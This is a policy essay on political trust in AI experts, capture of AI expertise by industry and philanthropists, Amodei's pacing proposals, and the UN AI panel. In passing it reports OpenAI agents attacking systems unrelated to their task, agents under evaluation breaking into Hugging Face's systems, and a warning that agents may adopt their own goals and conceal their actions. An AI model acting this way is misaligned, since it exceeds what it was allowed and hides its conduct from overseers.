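Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to study and test advanced models. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. In February, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the British institute's name to the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

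In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The center would still test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that Lutnick considered unnecessary burdens on American companies. In March the institute's parent agency had dropped "AI safety" from the skills it wanted in outside research partners and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias."

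Elected ministers are entitled to decide which risks a public body should study, and Christiano's division of labor would leave that choice to them. Both bodies kept much of their technical work. In Britain, a Labour government narrowed the focus of an institute that its Conservative predecessor had founded. The American change was more partisan, because it was part of a reversal of President Biden's AI policy and Lutnick presented earlier work as political. That gave Republicans who believed him a reason to doubt the institute's old findings and Democrats a reason to doubt its new ones, even if the same staff were running the same tests.

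### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

People who argue about AI sort one another into factions. "Doomer", usually an insult, means someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Some technologists who want faster progress have called themselves "effective accelerationists" since 2022, but critics also apply "accelerationist" to people who merely oppose regulation. In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because no company had moved far ahead of the rest.

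These labels conflate how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is with how much risk they would accept. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely may still want to develop AI faster, for fear that a hostile country will build it first. Listeners also learn from the labels which side a researcher is on before they hear the evidence, and Kahan's results suggest that many will then judge whether the researcher is an expert by that side.

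So far, the factions do not follow party lines. The signers of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser.

### Divisions inside the Trump administration

The administration came to office opposed to regulating AI, but by June 2026 it was intervening in the release of individual models. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that Lutnick had imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models. A year earlier, he had complained about the use of national security to justify regulation.

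Officials disagreed about who should be in charge and how quickly to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. He and his allies thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was not treating the matter urgently enough, while Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved. Sacks had left for a presidential advisory council and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, but Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued their campaign to override state AI laws. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the removal of American models from foreign use arbitrary and abrupt.

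Party affiliation cannot explain a dispute among people who all worked for the same president. Much of the account comes from anonymous sources, who may have wanted to make their allies look good, and some of the conflict was over who had authority. But the account suggests that officials who dislike regulation in principle may still want to control a model once they think it threatens the banks.

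### Is AI risk a partisan issue?

American voters' general concern about AI doesn't follow party. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) report that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021, but Democrats' concern rose from 46% in 2023 to 51%. Pew Research Center reports that the share among all adults rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

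The parties differ much more about whom to trust with regulation. Tech Brew (2025) reports a Pew survey in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while about a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union. Pew ran the survey two months after Trump returned to office, so the answers may reflect opinions of him more than opinions of regulation. When Biden was president, 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats feared that regulation would go too far, according to Governing (2023).

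Democrats and Republicans may be newly divided over the speed of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. Trump had by then opposed a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the poll's question differs from Pew's, so the two results do not show a trend. Fortune reports that most people in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, and that few Americans think either party would handle AI better than the other. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment.

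Trust in AI scientists is low but not very partisan. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked national samples of Americans to rate scientists on qualities such as competence, honesty and caution. They compared liberals with conservatives rather than Democrats with Republicans.

| | Liberal–conservative gap (5-point scale) | Variation that ideology explains |
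|---|---|---|
| Climate science (2023) | 1.32 | 31% |
| Science in general (2025) | 0.85 | 17% |
| AI science (2024) | 0.48 | 7% |
| AI science (2025) | 0.28 | 2% |

AI scientists scored worst on avoiding unintended consequences. Slashdot's *Survey Finds Public Perception of Scientists' Credibility Has Slipped* reports that 15% of respondents in the 2024 survey thought AI scientists shared their values, compared with 36% for scientists in general. If people judge experts by shared values, AI scientists start at a disadvantage with both parties. But many respondents may have been thinking of the people who build AI, and might have given different ratings to those who warn about it.

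Ideology also seems to matter little for views on regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statistical analysis with 14,239 observations, found that people's regulatory preferences were much more strongly related to seeing AI as a high risk than to being on the left or the right.

AI risk has not become a partisan issue among voters, although trust in the people who regulate it has. Politicians are more divided by party, but not consistently. The national parties have taken different positions on federal rules. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. But each party contains people who disagree with its position. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a Republican budget bill. In 2024 California's Democratic legislature passed a safety bill for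 the most capable models, and the state's Democratic governor vetoed it.

### Should experts stay out of policy?

Zhang's results are a good reason for scientific journals not to endorse candidates. Experts could also protect trust by reporting their findings without giving policy advice, but such advice seems to damage trust much less than endorsements do. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes an experiment with 1,235 Americans in which a fictional climate scientist could discuss policies and urge people to act without losing credibility. He lost some credibility only when he supported building new nuclear power plants.

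The evidence is mixed on whether protesting reduces scientists' credibility. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) surveyed 2,856 Americans and found that an environmental scientist who joined a climate protest was no less credible than one who only endorsed it. The protest did not increase support for the policy either. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) note that this study included no scientist who stayed out of activism. In their own two experiments, which included such a scientist, people rated activists as slightly less competent and more hypocritical.

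The public does not clearly want experts to stay out of policy debates. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, found that majorities in most countries want scientists to be more involved in policymaking. In the United States, opinion differs by party. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates. Experts who abstain might therefore reassure Republicans but disappoint Democrats.

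If experts stopped recommending policies, legislators would lose advice on which rules would work, and AI companies would probably keep lobbying anyway. Experts still wouldn't be neutral, because they would have to decide how to count doubtful test results. A reviewer in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (Issues in Science and Technology) calls Pielke's honest broker "a unicorn" if the term means an adviser without interests or prior values.

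### Should they declare their values?

Experts can instead give advice and say openly which values it depends on. *Values disclosures and trust in science* (2022), by Hicks and Lobato, tested whether this makes people trust them less. Their 988 American participants saw a slide by a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, who concluded either that BPA, a chemical in many consumer products, harms people or that it does not. On some slides, Spence also said that public health, or economic growth, should be a top national priority.

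Participants rated Spence's trustworthiness at 4.94 out of 7 when Spence declared a value and 5.05 otherwise, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment had found tentative signs that such declarations reduced trust. Spence's conclusion made a much larger difference, with ratings of 5.47 after finding harm and 4.48 after finding none. Ratings were also about 0.6 points higher when Spence declared a concern for public health rather than economic growth, regardless of which the participant valued more.

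This seems to conflict with Kahan's finding that people trust experts who share their values. One reason may be the sample, which contained more than twice as many liberals as conservatives. Another may be the subject. Hicks and Lobato chose BPA because it was less politically charged than issues such as climate change, while Kahan's three subjects already divided Americans. If the subject explains the difference, experts can declare their values with little loss of trust only before an issue becomes partisan, which would favor doing so on AI now.

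Nobody in these experiments was an AI expert, and a sentence on a slide is a much weaker signal than a career at an AI company or a campaign group. The results on BPA suggest that people may trust a researcher who calls a model dangerous more than one who calls it safe, even if the evidence is equally good. Still, the evidence favors openness over silence, provided experts keep their professional institutions out of elections. A panel on AI could ask each member to state, before seeing any test results, how much risk they would accept and for what benefits. Citizens could then distinguish disagreements about the evidence from those the members already had.

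## Whether industry and advocacy funders capture AI expertise

An expert's honest view of how much AI risk to accept can be shaped by who trained, hired or funded them. If most of a government's advisers depend on the same group, their advice may favor that group. *Capture* means steering a public or advisory body towards the interests of a group it should judge independently. Critics accuse both AI companies and the philanthropists who fund AI safety work of capturing AI expertise, and some also worry about conflicts of interest on the UN's scientific panel.

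### Routes of capture

A group can capture experts or officials in several ways:

- It can spend money on lobbyists and election campaigns.
- It can offer jobs, so that officials go easy on organizations they hope to work for.
- Its members can share an outlook with regulators, who may have studied and worked in the same places.
- It can control the agenda, so that legislators debate one danger or one kind of rule and overlook others.
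- It can fund research, and so influence which questions anyone studies.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who know they don't understand the technology ask for help from people who do, and many of those people work for the dominant companies.

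Companies certainly have most of the resources. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, they produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, although universities remained the leading source of highly cited papers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. In Washington, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures cited by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*

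Companies disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, however. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stricter rules.

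### What AI policy experts told interviewers

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They asked how the AI industry influences American policy. The table shows the six channels of influence that came up most often.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
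| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Taking part in policymaking directly, for example by lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers and think tanks, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from policymakers' deference to prestigious companies | 7 |
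| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Donations and job offers are not among the six. Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none, whereas economists traditionally describe large companies seeking strict rules to keep out competitors. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, though there was little federal AI law to capture in early 2024.

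Interviews suit this subject because most influence happens in private. They can show which channels informed observers believe companies use, but not how often companies use them or whether doing so changes any laws. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. They did not invite anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, so companies had no chance to give their side.

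Their definition also makes capture hard to prove, because it requires showing both that industry influence brought about a policy and that the policy harms the public interest. But the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. A licensing law written with industry's help may seem like a gift to large companies if you think the danger from AI is slight, but prudent if you think it is grave. Researchers can trace the influence, but whether it amounts to capture depends partly on how much risk people should accept.

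### What companies put in writing

Written comments on proposed rules leave a better record than private meetings. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. It tests for *information capture*, in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

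An analysis of comments from businesses, universities and civil society groups found little sign of such capture. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but other groups cited their own at similar rates. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

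These findings make it less likely that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence in public comments. But companies may not need to if officials accept their word because they built the technology. Tran and colleagues also note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, which they did not measure. The study provides little evidence about ordinary citizens, because the researchers left out 10,452 short submissions as unlikely to contain much substance, and individuals had sent about 80% of them.

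Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, where they consider companies' influence a threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they searched news articles about major AI events for known methods of corporate influence and identified 27 patterns. The university likens the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. That comparison should make legislators wary, but news reports are better evidence of what companies tried than of whether they succeeded.

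### Who writes Europe's technical standards

The European Union's AI Act gives companies a more formal role. Its requirements for high-risk AI systems are general. For example, developers must reduce the risks until what remains is "acceptable." The European Commission asked two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these requirements into technical standards, which their joint committee on AI is writing. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but once the Commission has approved one, anyone who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

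Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society groups. Critics, including Unver (2026), see a democratic deficit because unelected people decide much of what the law requires in practice.

The criticism is most persuasive where a standard sets how much risk is acceptable. A company engineer may know best how to measure the errors of a system that screens job applicants, but has no better claim than the applicants to say how many errors are tolerable. However, national standards bodies vote on the final texts, so 55% of the members does not mean 55% of the votes, and the Commission can refuse a standard or write its own specifications. These checks come only after years of drafting that few outsiders have followed.

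Companies hold so many seats partly because they can afford to send staff to meetings for years. Paying for trade unions, consumer groups and academics to attend would address the imbalance while keeping the engineers' knowledge. Legislators could also set the most important limits themselves and let the committee decide how to measure them.

### Philanthropists and the supply of worried experts

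Critics bring a similar charge against funders of work on AI's dangers. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Two months later Politico reported that RAND, a research organization that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

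The critics in these reports feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms, such as biased algorithms, and toward speculative catastrophes, and that they would promote licensing rules that suit the leading developers. The funder, Open Philanthropy, had ties to those developers, so philanthropy and industry are not entirely separate sources of influence. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and one of its founders is married to Anthropic's president.

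The funder and Horizon replied that Horizon runs its program independently and that fellows serve the offices they join, not a donor's agenda. Even if so, a funder can shift the balance of expert opinion without giving anyone instructions. Suppose 100 specialists are evenly divided on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and a philanthropist creates 50 new posts that all go to people who think it could. Two-thirds of the field now holds that view, although nobody has changed their mind. In Field's survey, most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program. AI companies shift the balance the other way, since people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build seldom apply to work there.

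Supporters of the fellowships can also argue that philanthropists balance industry's influence. Congress employs few people with technical training, so an office without a fellow might have to ask a company's lobbyist how a model works. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for the field. However, Wei was a fellow at RAND, and the interviews were about capture by industry, not by philanthropists. A legislature that paid for its own specialists would depend less on both companies and philanthropists.

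### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set off the most prominent dispute about capture in AI policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to the task they had been given. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

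1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other developers. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

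*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and a slower pace for the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the law would let the government block both the training and the release of models that posed an unacceptable risk. Public officials would therefore have the final say on how much risk to accept.

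### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, rejected both proposals. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he replied in September that the companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He accused them of wanting an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel," and an approval process that would replace their liability for harm. In November he called the proposed law "regulatory capture." *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, and that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customize.

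Sacks is right that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a company with $20 million spends half. But Amodei's proposals cover frontier models, which few small companies could afford to train. The objection would be stronger if the law also covered small models, as some safety advocates might want. VandeHei and Allen note that these advocates have long warned about models that anyone can download and alter.

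The voluntary agreement Sacks suggests could also draw antitrust scrutiny, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for legal protection. Amodei also argues that a voluntary agreement fails if even one company defects.

Wei and colleagues warn that businesses sometimes accuse others of capture to serve their own interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in startups generally gain from lighter rules. He may still be right about fixed costs, and Amodei may still be right about the danger despite Anthropic's interests.

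So far, there is little sign that Amodei has captured anyone. Eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed no new law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. At the White House on September 29, the companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. If that accord takes the place of a law, the result will be closer to what Wei's interviewees feared than to what Sacks describes.

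### Karpf's objection to companies writing the rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that the head of a company should not shape the rules for its industry. He argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants rivals to adopt tests and audits it already uses. He also notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public."

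Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they would not be independent if their pay came from people invested in Anthropic, and that if they earned a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earned, they would eventually apply to join the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

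Amodei's November essay partly addresses this concern. It says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself was already somewhat unfair in September, when Amodei asked governments to make the first step compulsory. But a law alone would not solve the problem of pay. The government could fund the evaluators through a levy on developers, choose them itself, and make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected.

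Other critics also suspect commercial motives. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs to keep what is effectively an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, outside experts and former government evaluators thought Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

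### Can a warning be both sincere and self-interested?

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the legal shops were closed. One person can have both moral and commercial motives. Amodei may believe that AI is dangerous and also know that the rules he favors would suit Anthropic. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Keeping that advantage makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it also makes their support weak evidence of sincerity.

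A company head's actions are better evidence of sincerity when they hurt the company. Suppose we think the head is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If a sincere head would certainly call for rules that also help the company, and a cynical one would do so 80% of the time, hearing such a call should raise our confidence that the head is sincere from 50% to only about 56%. But if a sincere head would accept a costly delay 40% of the time, and a cynical one 5% of the time, seeing the head accept one should raise our confidence from 50% to about 89%.

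Anthropic has made some apparent sacrifices. It delayed training its next model by about six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on improving its successors. Both are modest, and the delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), which are also among the company's most valuable property.

One of the November proposals would better test Amodei's sincerity. He suggests making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to build the next one. The leading company would usually have to wait first while its rivals caught up, so the rule would hurt Anthropic whenever it was ahead. Karpf's complaint that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic would therefore not apply to this one. If Anthropic lobbied for a long waiting period while it was leading, or accepted evaluators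 it could not dismiss, that would be strong evidence of sincerity. Seeking exemptions once the rules began to slow it down would count against Amodei.

None of this would show whether the warning is true, because a warning's accuracy doesn't depend on the motive behind it. Motives matter most when outsiders have to take a company's word for the danger, as they may if the company withholds the evidence. Officials who can test the models themselves have much less need to know why Amodei wants to slow down.

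## International scientific panels on AI

According to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to test frontier models themselves and have to rely on someone else's account of the danger. Governments have backed two international efforts to provide such an account, the UN panel itself and the International AI Safety Report. Both assess risks and leave governments to decide which to accept, much as Christiano would divide the work within one country.

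### What gives a panel standing

A scientific panel has little influence unless scientists consider its work sound, governments accept it as fair, and its findings bear on decisions they face. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues that these aims conflict. Governments that take part in the work may distort it, while scientists who work in isolation may produce findings that policymakers can't use.

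The usual model for an international AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose its questions, comment on drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. A government that has approved every line of a summary can't easily dismiss it. But each round of reports takes six to seven years, and Oweke says approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls line-by-line approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem.

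AI changes too fast for this method, because a report on the IPCC's schedule would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold in a year and more than a thousandfold in six years.

Acceptance by governments also differs from democratic legitimacy. Many of the governments that approve climate summaries do not answer to voters, so their approval gives their citizens no say.

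### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly established the panel through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on August 26, 2025. The resolution provides for 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel must publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year and may add briefs on particular subjects. Its remit excludes military AI.

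Secretary-General António Guterres held an open call for candidates and proposed 40, whom the General Assembly approved in February 2026. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reports that more than 2,600 people applied and that three UN bodies reviewed them. The American representative objected, saying the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and also complained that the selection was not transparent. The first objection is weak, because the panel has no authority over AI and is not allowed to recommend policies. The second is more reasonable, because criteria such as outstanding expertise and geographical balance are too broad to show how the 40 were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants.

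The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may have no more than two members from any one country or employer. Its *Panel Members* shows that only two of the 40 are American members, but at least seven have their main posts in the United States. The members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis all teach at American universities. They may know their home countries well, but a panel balanced by nationality can still have many members who work in the same country.

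### The dispute over government influence

The AI panel has no equivalent of the IPCC's plenary, in which all member governments decide the IPCC's rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, as well as more say in nominating experts. Rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not specify how the panel should set its own rules.

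The rich countries' position protects scientists from political pressure, but it also suits those countries, whose universities, companies and donors already influence AI research. Developing countries have fewer other ways to be heard. The panel cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. A plenary would have given these countries a formal role. It would also have let the United States, which opposed the panel's appointment, dispute every sentence of the panel's reports, and the first report would probably not have appeared within months.

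Governments still have some power over the panel. At the session that opens in September 2027, well before the members' terms end, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel. The panel also depends on voluntary contributions, which donors can stop.

### Evidence that may come too late

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on July 1, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Its central finding is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which act on their own to pursue goals, will follow instructions.

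It could not reach confident conclusions on several questions that matter to policy, including how AI will affect employment, how much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons, and how well existing AI governance works.

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may not get it until it is too late to act. The panel took the idea from the International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious harm.

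Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new kind of AI system will cause a disaster unless governments require a safeguard, and that the disaster would cost 50 times as much as the safeguard. Research will eventually show whether the danger is real. If it is, there is a 60% chance that the disaster comes before research gives the answer. The expected cost of waiting is then about 1.5 times the cost of the safeguard, so governments that want to minimize expected costs should require it now, even though it will probably prove unnecessary. If the chance that the disaster comes first is only 10%, the expected cost of waiting is about 0.3 times the cost of the safeguard, and they should wait.

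Scientists can help estimate these chances, but the relative severity of the disaster is partly a value judgment, so the panel can describe the dilemma but not resolve it.

Briefs from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are one way to get evidence to governments sooner. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published its assessment, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on September 21. It concluded that the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

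The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, which helps explain how the panel could respond within months. But Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one unedited as world leaders gathered in New York.

### Members and donors with ties to AI companies

Four members work mainly for large American technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. The limit of two members per employer does not cap the industry's total. Oweke says that nearly all governments wanted to keep the panel independent of these companies, but doubts that this is possible with four of their employees on it.

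During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended barring anyone with direct ties to industry or government from the main expert committee. That rule would have excluded all four and deprived the panel of people who know from the inside how companies build and test AI. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels draw on private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. Panels can do both more easily if companies give evidence than if their employees help write the conclusions.

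Ties to governments can also create conflicts. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained from the vote on the panel's members because of the Russian nominee, who it said was managing a leading state-owned bank. The panel's list describes the nominee, Andrei Neznamov, as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, so Ukraine had grounds for concern even if it exaggerated his position at the bank.

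The influence that four of the panel's 40 members could have depends on how it makes decisions. If every member must agree, one person can weaken a finding, but if the majority decides, four can't outvote the other 36. In its July report, the panel says only that the report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and to present competing views where members disagree.

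Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel has published no declarations of its members' interests. The founding resolution requires members to disclose conflicts on an ongoing basis, but not publicly. The European Medicines Agency puts members' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the panel publish the declarations and create a similar committee, with rules on when members must step aside. They stress that the lack of public disclosure is not evidence of capture.

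The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy built on technology wealth. The panel has not said how much each gave. BizPac Review, a conservative American site, reports in *Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest allegations* (2026) that Omidyar Network has invested in Anthropic, citing a disclosure by the Guardian. Ahmed (2026) reported on September 25, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

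A conflict of interest is a reason to check the panel's work, but it doesn't prove that anyone changed it. The July report says that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, a finding developers are unlikely to welcome. Funding could still affect what the panel emphasizes. Tucker and colleagues find it unclear why the report gives catastrophic risks more attention than the harms of existing systems, and note that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that warnings of existential risk work as free advertising for AI companies. If both reassuring and alarming reports can serve the industry, readers can't detect its influence from the conclusions alone and need to know who chose the topics and what interests those people had.

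### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders mandated the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government commissions it, and the UK AI Security Institute runs its secretariat with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, which appeared in February 2026.

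Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations comment on drafts, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. China nominated an expert, but the United States is not among the countries listed. The report makes no policy recommendations.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments do | Help set questions, review drafts, approve summaries | Appoint the members | Nominate experts who comment on drafts |
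| Who has the last word | Governments, on the summaries | The panel | The chair |
| Time between reports | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between | About one year |

The nominated experts can't veto anything. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate," and Bengio has ultimate responsibility. Bengio and colleagues often present uncertainty as a range of outcomes. For example, they say AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Policymakers can see from such a range how many possibilities to prepare for, but not which experts expect which outcome, or why.

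The two bodies are not independent of each other. Besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the Safety Report and sit on the UN panel, and the panel's report cites the Safety Report repeatedly. When the two reach the same conclusion, their agreement gives governments weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies would.

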